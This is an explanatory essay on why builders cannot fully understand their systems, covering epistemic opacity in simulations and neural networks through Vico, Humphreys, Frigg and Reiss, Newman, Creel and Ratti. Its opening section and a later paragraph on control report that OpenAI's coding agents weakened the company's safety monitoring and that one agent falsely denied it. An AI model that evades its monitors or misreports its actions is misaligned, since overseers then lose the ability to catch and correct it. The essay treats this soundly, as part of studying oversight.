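# Understanding and controlling systems that their builders cannot fully explain

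## What is the gap between building a system and understanding it?

People often build systems they cannot fully explain. Weather simulations, airliners, large computer programs and neural networks (the technology behind today's artificial intelligence) all do things that their builders can explain only after long study, or not at all. This matters in practice because people have to control these systems, repair them and stop them when they go wrong. Artificial intelligence is the most pressing case in 2026, though far from the first.

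In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that AI agents (programs that use one of its models to carry out tasks) had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work, and that one agent had then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggested that this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". OpenAI lacked this explanation even though it had trained the models itself and had access to every number inside them.

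### The maker's claim to know

The admission sounds strange because of an old assumption that whoever makes a thing knows it. Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, gave the assumption its best-known form in 1710, when he wrote that the true (*verum*) and the made (*factum*) are interchangeable. He was arguing against René Descartes, who took clear and distinct ideas as the mark of truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)* explains that, on Vico's view, only God can know nature because God made it, while people can know the human world because they made that. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* points out that Vico did allow that people could predict and control natural events without fully understanding them. He would not have expected the same of things people had built.

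Esposito follows this idea forward to the physicist Richard Feynman and a message that the J. Craig Venter Institute coded into the genome of its synthetic bacterium: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." Taken literally, this means only that building is necessary for understanding. The institute's later work suggests that it isn't sufficient. In 2016 its researchers made a living cell with just 473 genes but could not say what 149 of them did.

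Vico's principle is hard to apply to machines, partly for a reason he gave himself. Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, reconstructs Vico's ranking of the sciences by certainty. Arithmetic and geometry come first, because people invent the unit and the point and so make all the elements they reason about. Mechanics ranks below them and physics lower still, because these sciences deal with matter, which people did not make. An engineer can choose the steel for a machine, for example, but does not decide how steel cracks.

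Even when people make every part of a system, they can fail to foresee the consequences. People invented all the rules of chess, yet for over a century their handbooks treated the ending of two bishops against a knight as generally a draw, until Ken Thompson's computer analysis in the 1980s showed that the bishops usually win. Similarly, a programmer may have written every line of an ordinary program and still not know what the lines will do together.

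Defenders of maker's knowledge respond that knowing something takes more than building it. In Luciano Floridi's *A defence of constructionism*, a person knows something when they can build or model it and can also fit what they learn into the network of relations that accounts for it. Their expertise grows with the range and depth of the questions they can answer. This account seems right, but it concedes that someone can build a system without understanding it well.

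### Four things to know about a system

Knowing a system can mean at least four things: knowing how people built it, how it behaves, how it works inside, and why its design succeeds where another would fail. Builders often know some of these without the others.

Take a bridge. The engineers of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened in June 2000, knew every cable in it and could calculate the load on each. They did not know how it would behave under a crowd. On the opening day the deck swayed sideways so much that people clutched the handrails, and two days later it closed. The engineering firm, Arup, then had people walk across in growing numbers. On one span the sway stayed small until about 160 people were walking and then grew quickly. Arup concluded from its tests that each walker pushes sideways with a force roughly proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

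F ≈ kv

A force of that form adds energy to the sway and counteracts damping, the friction that brings a moving structure to rest. Past a critical number of walkers, the crowd cancels all the damping. Arup fitted dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002 without the wobble. Researchers disputed for much longer why people walk in a way that produces this force. Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that the wobble can begin because each person is trying to keep their balance, even if nobody is in step. The usual explanation had been that walkers fall into step with one another.

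A weather simulation leaves a different gap in understanding. Its programmers wrote the equations that the computer solves for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Meteorologists know well how the simulation behaves, because they can compare its forecasts with the actual weather every day. They also know broadly why the design works, because most of the equations come from established physics. But they cannot follow a particular run step by step and say why a storm turned north on the fourth day, because the computer performs far more operations than anyone could check in a lifetime. Some of the steps are also approximations. A single cloud may be smaller than the cells into which the simulation divides the air, so modellers estimate its effect with a formula and set some of its constants by trying values and keeping the ones that work. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically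 opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to trust its result.

With a neural network the holes are larger, and the reason lies in how people make one.

### How people train a neural network

A neural network is a very long calculation made of simple steps. Each small unit in it takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

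y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The output y goes on to other units, layer after layer. The builders choose the architecture (how many units there are and what connects to what), the training data, and an objective, which is a formula that scores how wrong an answer is. They do not choose the weights, which start out random. For a language model, a training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the network predict the next word or piece of a word, and computes the error L. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

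w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further rounds of training then reward the kinds of answer that the builders want. At no stage does anyone write a rule such as "leave the monitoring switched on" into the network. The builders can supply examples and rewards that favour such behaviour, and afterwards they can test whether the network has picked it up.

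Daboin explains that Vico defined science as knowledge of how a thing comes to be. By that definition, the builders of a neural network have a nearly complete science of it, because they can write down its architecture, training procedure and objective. But they cannot fully explain how the finished model arrives at many of its answers, as Space Daily's *The strange truth about today's most powerful AI* (2026) observes.

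The builders can print out every weight, even the 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), so secrecy is not the obstacle. Beisbart (2026), in a book chapter on opacity in machine learning, attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of informative higher-level descriptions. A list of weights is a bit like a list of the atoms in a clock, which is complete but doesn't show which atoms form a spring. Researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to supply the missing descriptions, so far with partial success.

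The fourth kind of knowledge is patchy too. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why some models do so well on new data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures whose labels they had replaced at random, so that there was no pattern to find. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, which meant that networks of that size could have memorised their ordinary training pictures as well. The usual theory explained success on new cases by a model's limited capacity to memorise, so it could not explain why these networks, when trained on correctly labelled pictures, did well on new ones. Theorists have since proposed several explanations, but engineers went on building such networks without waiting for one.

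Builders learn how a system behaves by testing it. Even extensive tests may cover only a tiny part of what users will type or what an agent will come across in its work.

### Understanding and control

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation offers one way to judge which of these kinds of knowledge amounts to understanding. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that a good explanation lets people answer what-if questions about how things would have gone if some factor had been different. Knowing what usually goes with what isn't enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand will not bring rain. Woodward's questions concern interventions like that push. An intervention on one thing, with respect to a second, changes the first so that any change in the second has to come about through the change in the first.

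In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, the kinetic theory of gases lets a physicist see, without calculating, that heating a gas in a closed container raises its pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

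These two accounts can lead to different conclusions about simulations. A forecaster with a good simulation can answer many what-if questions about tomorrow's weather by changing the inputs and running it again. On a generous reading of Woodward, that may be enough. It may not be enough on de Regt's criterion if the forecaster has no idea what the result will be until the run finishes. The difference matters in practice when there is no time for another run.

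Both accounts support a working definition in which understanding a system means grasping how its parts and its behaviour depend on one another. People show this grasp by answering what-if questions correctly. Correct answers are good evidence of understanding but not proof, since a person could read some of them off a long enough crib sheet. An explanation is an account of why a system did what it did. Even a true explanation can leave people no better at predicting what the system would do under other conditions.

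Control is the ability to bring a system to a chosen state, keep it there, and correct or stop it when it leaves that state. An overseer is a person responsible for watching a system and intervening, whether or not they built it. What-if knowledge seems to be what an overseer needs, because choosing an action means comparing what would happen with and without it. Records of past behaviour are a weaker guide, because intervening may create conditions nobody has observed.

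It is less clear how much of this knowledge an overseer needs. Arup needed to know how added damping would affect the sway, but not why people walk as they do. Someone who pulls a plug may need to know only that the machine will stop. But control that relies on a single prediction can fail if the prediction is wrong. A monitoring system depends on the assumption that an alert will reach a human if an agent misbehaves, and OpenAI's agents undermined that assumption.

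### Two early warnings

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a problem of timing in a 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He cited game-playing programs that learned from experience as evidence against the view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. One of them, a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, came to beat Samuel.

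Wiener's argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not cleverer. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but the machine might finish its task long before then, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". One of his examples was a machine that plays war games under rules for victory that do not match what the country wants. Such a machine might win on points with a policy that sacrifices the country's survival. Wiener therefore thought that understanding had to keep pace with the machine's performance to prevent disasters. The argument is strongest where nobody can pause the machine. An operator who can halt it after each step and inspect it has time for criticism, but loses much of the speed that made the machine worth having.

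By 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that the possibility Wiener had described was already ordinary fact. "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, attributes the problem more to the size and age of systems than to their speed. Teams of programmers build large systems over many years. Few of these systems rest on a worked-out theory of their task, and most are collections of rules of thumb that programmers patched whenever a case came up that the rules did not handle. By the time an organisation depends on such a system, most of its programmers have left, and no person or small group can understand the whole.

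Weizenbaum concluded that computers would make decisions, or help to make them, by criteria that nobody could state any longer. He also concluded that people who do not understand a program in detail leave its old rules alone and add new ones, because they cannot tell what a substantial change will do and it may break the whole system beyond recovery. The organisation can still run the system, but it has lost control in the sense that it no longer dares to correct it.

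He probably overstated how fixed such systems become, since organisations do sometimes replace old programs, at great expense. The programmers he had in mind had also each understood their piece of the system when they wrote it, and a patient successor could hope to recover that understanding from the code. Nobody chose a neural network's weights, so there is no such understanding to recover.

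## What did Paul Humphreys mean by epistemic opacity?

Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia, was interested in calculations that nobody works through, unlike the programs that worried Weizenbaum, whose programmers had at least thought through each piece. According to Crooked Timber (2026), he noticed about thirty years ago that physicists were relying on Monte Carlo simulations, which work by random sampling, even though some of these were impossible to follow in practice. So the fact that nobody could follow a neural network was not, by itself, a reason to reject its results.

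The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives a simple example of a Monte Carlo calculation. A computer drops points at random into a square with a circle that just fits inside it. The share of points that land in the circle is roughly π/4, so four times that share estimates π. Anyone can see why the method works, but while a patient person could check a hundred points, nobody is going to check ten billion.

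### The two definitions

In his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys called the path from the start of a simulation to its end opaque because most of the steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". He had only the one term then. Five years later, in the journal *Synthese*, he divided it in two. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines the terms in this way, apart from small changes of wording:

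- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X exactly when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

Philosophers often call the first kind weak opacity. With E for the set of relevant elements, the definitions come to this:

Weak: for some e in E, X does not know e at t.

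Essential: given X's nature, it is impossible that X knows e for every e in E.

Essential opacity makes it impossible to know every element of a process, but each element may still be knowable on its own. A meteorologist may be able to check any one addition in a simulation and still be unable to check them all, so spot checks remain possible.

The definitions apply to processes. Humphreys insists that a file of code becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it. San Pedro concludes from this, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that equations and algorithms are not opaque in themselves, though running them may be.

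Opacity is also relative to an agent. The way a bookbinder makes a book is opaque to most readers but not to the bookbinder. When philosophers call simulations opaque without saying to whom, they usually mean opaque to a human of ordinary abilities.

Weak opacity can change as people learn. An apprentice who doesn't know how the binding holds in March may know by June. The definition of essential opacity doesn't mention a time t, because no amount of study changes the agent's nature. San Pedro treats essential opacity as a special case of weak opacity in which the ignorance is permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a different kind of opacity, because its source is the agent's nature and because every agent with that nature faces the same obstacle. These descriptions are compatible, since anything essentially opaque to a person is also weakly opaque to them at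 every moment, though the reason is different, and so is the remedy, if there is one.

"Nature" is the vaguest word in the definitions. It presumably covers human memory, speed and lifespan, but it is less clear whether it covers pencils, colleagues and other computers. If a person with a checking program counts as the agent, far fewer processes are beyond checking, but the person cannot follow the checking program itself. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), Ramón Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the agent's limitations.

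### Which elements are relevant?

For Humphreys, what someone needs to know about a process depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output before they can trust a reading.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) thinks that this vagueness creates a dilemma. He gives the example of a run of a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. If the elements of the run are large stages, such as the computed state of the climate at a given date, they are clearly relevant, but there are few enough for a scientist to inspect, so the run isn't opaque. If the elements are single additions, no scientist can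 inspect them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so again the run may not be opaque.

One possible answer is that an addition is relevant if an error in it could change the result enough to matter. In a forecast of next week's storms, a very small error can grow until it moves the predicted storm, so many additions are relevant. In a century-long average, most small errors probably have little effect. Relevance then depends on what the user wants from the run. Beisbart rejects a reply along these lines because it makes opacity depend on arbitrary interests. But an interest in whether a forecast is right is hardly arbitrary, and Humphreys meant the definition to be relative from the start.

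He also asks what it means to know an element. A person might know that a step exists, what it is for, or whether its result is correct. Humphreys comes closest to an answer when he writes that no human can "examine and justify every element" of the computation, which suggests that knowing a step means having checked it.

### The arithmetic of checking

Take a computation of 10¹⁵ operations, and a person who checks one every second without sleeping. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the work takes

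10¹⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ years,

or about 32 million years. The fastest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second and would finish the original computation in about a thousandth of a second. In a life of eighty years the checker would get through some 2.5 billion operations.

Humphreys made his claim about groups as well as individuals, and for groups the impossibility is less clear. If the computer recorded every intermediate result, the checkers could divide the list among themselves. At one operation per second each, eight billion people would need about 35 hours to check 10¹⁵ operations, which is absurd but not impossible. They would need about 4,000 years for 10²¹ operations, and more than a million years for the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. There is no sharp line beyond which human nature rules out the checking, but somewhere in this range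 "impossible in practice" becomes a fair description.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how human computers divided up the work of producing giant mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each needed to follow only their own step, but a leading mathematician could, at least in principle, survey the whole calculation. Humphreys says this changed in the 1940s, when scientists first automated the process of getting from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it were inaccessible to any human.

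Removing epistemic opacity, as Humphreys defined it, is not enough for understanding. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has confirmed that each is correct. The simulation is not opaque to her in Humphreys' sense, but she may still not grasp how the steps are connected. She may know that a variable passed 1 at some step without knowing which earlier values caused this or what would have happened if one of them had been different. She cannot answer what-if questions about the simulation, so she does not understand it. Removing opacity may not be necessary either, since Humphreys himself observed in 2004 that leaving out details can help people to understand.

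### The anthropocentric predicament

Humphreys's larger argument was that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers from Locke to Kant had written about knowledge as something that humans have, and most philosophers of science still assumed that humans do the science. But in a growing number of fields, the better authority is no longer a person. This raises the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, which Humphreys called the anthropocentric predicament.

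Philosophers have long asked how people can know the world when they can see it only from a human point of view. Simulations raise a different problem because they have to suit the computer as well as people, whereas earlier theories and diagrams were made to suit human minds. Designers write the equations in a form the machine can process efficiently, then add images or summaries so that people can interpret the output.

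Humphreys distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which machines carry out part of the science and humans still have to deal with it, from an automated scenario, in which machines carry out all of it. A fully automated science would not need graphs that people can read, and its methods could ignore human limits. Those limits matter in the hybrid scenario because somebody has to interpret the result and decide what to do about it. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but he expected the hybrid one to last for the near term and confined the 2009 paper to it. Essential opacity is a particular problem for hybrid science because people are still expected to judge work that is impossible for them to follow.

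### The quarrel with Frigg and Reiss

Humphreys's 2009 paper replied to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued in *The Philosophy of Simulation* (2009) that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They separated two questions. The first is whether the equations describe the real system well, which can be asked of any model, including those that people solve on paper. The second is whether the computer's numbers are close enough to the true solution of the equations, which is a question for mathematicians once somebody has decided how close is close enough. They thought neither question required a new philosophy of science.

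Frigg and Reiss's main example was a double pendulum, which has a hinge in its arm. With the hinge locked, it is an ordinary pendulum, and its equation has a solution that people can write down. With the hinge free, the equations have no such solution, and a computer has to approximate the motion. Frigg and Reiss argued that this makes the mathematics harder but doesn't change how the equations relate to the world, since their symbols still stand for physical quantities such as momentum and the angle at the hinge.

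Humphreys answered that his critics had explained what the symbols mean but not how people apply them. Chemists know what the terms of quantum mechanics refer to, but they can calculate energy levels directly from the theory only for the smallest molecules. For the rest they use approximations, which they choose partly according to what their computers can handle. He also argued that a mathematical problem can still be philosophical. Philosophers have long debated Gödel's incompleteness theorems, for example, which are mathematical results.

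Humphreys disagreed with Frigg and Reiss most deeply about whether it matters what is possible in principle. They had remarked that nothing would be lost if a future computer could instantly calculate every state of a system. Humphreys called this a "philosophical fantasy". A prediction has to come before the event, so a weather model is useless for forecasting if its run finishes after the weather has happened. For the same reason, he thought it irrelevant that someone could, in principle, work through a simulation by hand.

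Humphreys agreed with Frigg and Reiss that simulations do not create a parallel world in which scientists experiment, and that the existing philosophy of models could help to explain how simulations work. They in turn accepted that simulations are new in one respect. When a model that people can solve on paper gives the wrong answer, and nobody has made a mistake in solving it, the fault must lie in its assumptions. When a simulation gives the wrong answer, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the method of calculation or both. A right answer is not much more informative, because two errors may have cancelled out.

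The philosopher Eric Winsberg has taken this point further. Modellers sometimes choose equations specifically to offset the errors that come from dividing continuous time and space into steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is then hard even to say what it would mean to test the equations and the calculation separately. This weakens the division between the two that Frigg and Reiss relied on. They were probably right that much of the philosophy of simulation repeats older debates about models. But opacity still makes it harder for people repairing a simulation to locate a fault, whether or not that problem is new.

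### Can a new formula remove essential opacity?

Frigg and Reiss also imagined that a mathematician might invent a class of functions that solves the double pendulum, and they thought this would leave the model's relation to the world unchanged. Humphreys disagreed, and made a large concession by saying that such a solution would remove the opacity between the model and its application.

Three pages earlier, Humphreys had called that opacity essential. Essential opacity comes from human nature, which a new class of functions would not change, so it is puzzling that the opacity could go away.

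San Pedro tests the idea on a simple pendulum of length L, whose angle θ obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. He treats this equation as one that a computer must solve numerically. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation with a simple solution:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle at which someone releases the pendulum. Anyone with school mathematics can check this, so the expert's knowledge that small swings permit the shortcut seems to have removed the opacity. San Pedro concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque. He also considers the obvious objection, that somebody who solves the equation on paper is no longer running a computer simulation. His answer is that "simulation" can cover the whole practice of building, simplifying and solving a model.

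The shortcut has a price, because it works only for small swings. For a pendulum released from the horizontal it gives a period about 15 per cent too short. But mathematicians did find the functions that the full equation needs. Niels Henrik Abel and Carl Jacobi developed elliptic functions in the 1820s, and these solve it exactly for swings of any size. The period is

T = 2π√(L/g) ÷ M(1, cos(θ₀/2)).

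A person can find M by hand in a few minutes by taking the ordinary average of the two numbers and the square root of their product, then repeating with the two results until they agree. For a pendulum released from the horizontal, the numbers start at 1 and 0.7071, move to 0.8536 and 0.8409, and then meet at 0.8472. A simulation that follows the pendulum moment by moment might take thousands of steps to reach the same period.

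An analytic solution removes opacity only if people can also evaluate it in a manageable number of steps, so Humphreys conceded slightly too much. In 1912 Karl Sundman published a series that solves the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under their mutual gravity, for almost all starting conditions. By an estimate from 1930, astronomers would have to add up at least 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ terms to get a useful answer from it.

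The word "essential" is accurate if it describes a particular process, because humans could never check a run of 10¹⁵ operations, whatever mathematicians discover later. Mathematicians may still discover a different process that answers the same question and that people can follow. The word fits badly if it describes the relation between a model and its application, which is how Humphreys put it when he made the concession, because then the opacity depends on the mathematics available at the time. Beisbart objects that defining opacity as an impossibility leaves no way to overcome it. That is true of a single run, but people can switch to a different method.

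### From steps to representations

In his later work Humphreys turned to machine learning, where the number of steps in a computation was only part of the difficulty. In 2017 he and Rafael Alvarado proposed that a representation is opaque if it does not present both the states of a system and the rules that link them in a form that humans can scrutinise, interpret and understand. By 2021 he was writing about the "representational opacity" of deep neural networks.

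A weather simulation performs too many operations for anyone to follow, but people gave each of its main variables a meaning, such as the air pressure in one cell of the grid. By contrast, a person might check every multiplication in a neural network, even a small one, and still not know what any of the numbers stand for. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains that for Humphreys a network's representations are implicit, meaning that people need further inference to find out what they refer to, and distributed, meaning that one feature involves many units and one unit takes part in many features.

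Two units are enough to show the idea. Suppose that a network has to keep track of temperature a and humidity b, and that its units hold

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b.

Neither unit represents temperature on its own, but anyone who knows the formula a = (h₁ + h₂)/2 can calculate it from both. In a large trained network, nobody wrote such a formula, and there may be no familiar word for what it would recover. Humphreys suggested that these networks might pick out aspects of the world that people are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret. He and Alvarado asked whether some representations are permanently unknowable, but asking this does not establish that any are. No calculation like the one that gave 32 million years settles the question, because what is missing is a translation into terms people understand, and researchers may yet find one.

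Ratti draws on this work to argue that scientists who use machine learning lose what he calls epistemic control. He adapts the notion from a debate about autonomous weapons and gives it two conditions, both matters of degree. "Tracking" requires a method to respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept. "Tracing" requires that at least one scientist be able to follow, in the field's own terms, how the method reached its result. Opaque representations threaten both. For example, a network may learn to label scans as cancerous based on a non-medical mark in the images, and doctors who cannot tell what it is responding to may not notice.

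Having built this argument on Humphreys' behalf, Ratti rejects its pessimistic conclusion. How much the opacity matters, he argues, depends on the goal. A biologist who wants to know the mechanism of a cancer cannot get it from a model whose parts match no known genes or processes. A biologist who only wants to sort tumours into types can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also shape the system by choosing its data and deciding which errors count most. For instance, they may score a tumour detector by

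F = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R),

where P is the share of its alarms that are correct, R is the share of real tumours that it finds, and β is a number that they pick. A detector with P = 0.9 and R = 0.6 ties with one that has these figures reversed if β is 1. If β is 2 the scores are 0.64 and 0.82, and the detector that misses fewer tumours wins.

This is a fair correction to the idea that machines have pushed people out of science altogether, but it offers less reassurance about any particular result. Comparing a model's output with other measurements will not expose a misleading mark if all the test images contain it. Ratti also accepts that the models influence science in turn, since a field that adopts opaque models may drift from explaining towards predicting, which the models do well.

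Humphreys's "epistemic control" differs from control in the ordinary sense. Tracing is a form of understanding, so anyone who cannot understand a model has by definition lost some epistemic control. A hospital can still withdraw a tumour detector without knowing what any unit in it represents, provided that someone notices it has gone wrong.

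## Can better design or more expertise remove opacity?

Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine Thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them. A hospital that wants to find out what its tumour detector responds to could face all three. The company that sells the detector may refuse to release the model. If the company agrees, the hospital may have nobody who can read it. If the hospital hires specialists, they may study the model for months and still be unable to say why it flagged a particular scan.

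When a system is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, giving people access removes the opacity. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) says the program's documentation indicates that outsiders cannot see into it because it is proprietary, not because it is too complex. A court could remove this opacity by ordering the owner to disclose the formula. Some owners have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a spam filter would help spammers, but they can still show the program to an auditor in confidence.

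Teaching can overcome technical illiteracy if somebody understands the system well enough to teach it. A loan officer, for example, can learn to read a ten-factor scoring formula in a few weeks. But OpenAI's researchers lacked an explanation for their agents' behaviour, and neither access to the system nor a course would have given them one.

That leaves Burrell's third form of opacity, in which a system may be hard to follow because it is large, because people built it badly, or because nobody wrote its rules. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

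### Is opacity just bad engineering?

Julian Newman of Birkbeck College, London, argues in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (2015) that well-designed software is not opaque, however large it is. He thinks philosophers have mistaken poor workmanship for a limit of the human mind. Good designers divide software into modules, each with a definite job, that exchange information only through stated inputs and outputs. When something goes wrong, a programmer can find and fix the faulty module without changing the rest. Simulations become opaque when their builders skip this work and rely on kludges, which are clumsy fixes that get the program running but that nobody understands well. Programmers call the extra work these shortcuts cause later technical debt.

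His best evidence comes from a commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. As Newman reports in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015), Li and colleagues found in 2011 that defects spanning several components needed more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects within one, and were six to eight times as likely to remain in the next release. This is good evidence that a program's structure affects how easily people can repair it. It is weaker evidence that good structure would remove the opacity, since some defects may span several components because the task does.

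Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that climate models are "analytically impenetrable", meaning that modellers cannot trace a model's successes and failures to particular assumptions. The parts that simulate air, sea and ice interact all the time, so it is hard to draw clean boundaries between them. Modellers use kludges to make these parts work together, and each new model inherits parts of older ones that are difficult to change.

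Suppose one team's clouds in a climate model reflect 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight and another team's sea ice reflects 3 watts too little. The errors cancel, so the model's total is right. If the first team corrects its clouds, the total becomes wrong, and a newcomer might reasonably conclude that the correction was a mistake.

Newman blames such problems on bad practice, although he has some sympathy for the blurred boundaries because they may make a model more realistic. He also cites a study of defects in three climate models, by Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook, as a sign that not all climate models are impenetrable. But a defect count mostly measures how often code departs from what its programmers intended, and the clouds in the example may behave exactly as intended.

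A climate model can also have well-organized code and still produce a climate that is hard to explain. HadCM3, Beisbart's example, has separate components for the atmosphere and the ocean, which exchange information once per simulated day. A programmer can check the ocean component's arithmetic without running the atmosphere. But nobody can tell from the ocean component alone how the simulated sea will behave once the winds change, because the sea also warms the air that drives it. Newman therefore seems to be right about programming errors, and Lenhard and Winsberg about why a simulated climate turns out as it does.

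### Counting the paths

Newman grants that nobody can check every path through a large program, but says that with good design nobody has to. A program branches wherever it has an instruction of the form "if this, do that; otherwise do something else". If the branches are independent, so that any outcome of one can occur with any outcome of the others, n branches give 2ⁿ paths. Symons and Alvarado (2016), in *Can we trust Big Data?*, consider a program of 1,000 lines with one branch in every ten. It has 100 branches, and so

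2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ paths.

A computer that tested a billion paths a second would need about 40 trillion years, or some 3,000 times the age of the universe. At the same density, 3,000 lines contain 300 branches, which give

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ paths.

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a 3,000-line program is small. Real programs often have fewer paths because the result of one test can determine the result of another (a number above 5 is also above 3), though loops can add more.

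Dividing a program into modules can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. Suppose a designer divides the 300 branches among 30 modules. Each module has ten branches and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, so a tester who can treat the modules separately needs only 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 tests. Symons and Alvarado object that interactions between modules create untested paths. This is true, but the number of paths depends on how many modules interact at once. If trouble arises only between pairs of modules, there are 435 pairs with 1,024² combinations each, or about 456 million tests, which a computer can manage. The number approaches 10⁹⁰ again only when each module's behaviour depends on what happened in all the others. Good design can often prevent this in a payroll system, but it is much harder to prevent in a climate model.

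Symons and Alvarado also doubt that testers can rely on a sample of paths, because testers cannot assume that errors are scattered at random. This seems too strong, because the errors don't have to be random if the tester picks the runs at random. After 3,000 randomly chosen runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 runs of that sort fail. The real weakness of sampling is that it gives no assurance about other sorts of run and doesn't help testers find the cause of a failure.

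Their main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into Google's search engine. It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and from 2011 it overestimated the number of cases 100 times out of 108. Different researchers blamed the season, differences in age and region, or Google's own changes to the search engine, which altered what people typed. None of these causes is an untested path through the code, and the estimates could have been just as wrong if every line had worked as intended.

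### Three kinds of transparency

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three things a person might know about a program. In Doboszewski and Elder's summary, these are how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Take a program that averages the temperatures from ten weather stations. The algorithm is simple: add the readings and divide by ten. The code settles details that this description leaves out, such as what to do about a broken station. Suppose that the stations record a missing reading as −999, and that the code has no line to skip it. One morning nine stations report 15 °C and the tenth is broken, so the program calculates

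(9 × 15 − 999) ÷ 10 = −86.4 °C.

Explaining this result requires knowing more than the algorithm. Someone who has read the code knows that it could happen, but has to look at that morning's data to find out that it did.

Documentation, access to the code and a log of the run would each fill one of these gaps. None of them would give the builders of a large neural network a description of the algorithm that its trained weights carry out. Publishing the code might answer most questions about COMPAS, but it would answer few about a language model.

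### Degrees and difficulty

Transparency of any of these kinds can be partial. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees, which vary with the person, the time and the process. Where opacity is essential in Humphreys' sense, the person's nature sets a minimum degree. San Pedro does not say how to measure the degrees. The share of steps that a person has checked would be a poor measure, because someone who had checked nine of the ten temperature readings could still have missed the only one that mattered.

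He also worries that when an expert simplifies a simulation, as he did by replacing sin θ with θ for a pendulum, the opacity may only move from the computer into the expert's head. For the pendulum this is a small worry, because the expert can show that the error is at most θ³/6, which is less than 0.0002 for a swing of 0.1 radians (about six degrees). Anyone who knows some calculus can check that bound. A climate modeller who sets a cloud constant by feel can show much less to justify the choice. In that case the opacity has moved into the modeller's head, and the reasons for the choice may be lost when the modeller retires.

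Beisbart redefines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. On his definition, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and used it for the first time would find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. Knowledge is easier to gain than understanding. To know why HadCM3 predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, scientists need to know the model's starting state and equations, and that the program solves those equations accurately enough. To understand the result, they must also be able to work out how it would change if they treated clouds differently, or what they would have to alter to get 0.32 metres instead.

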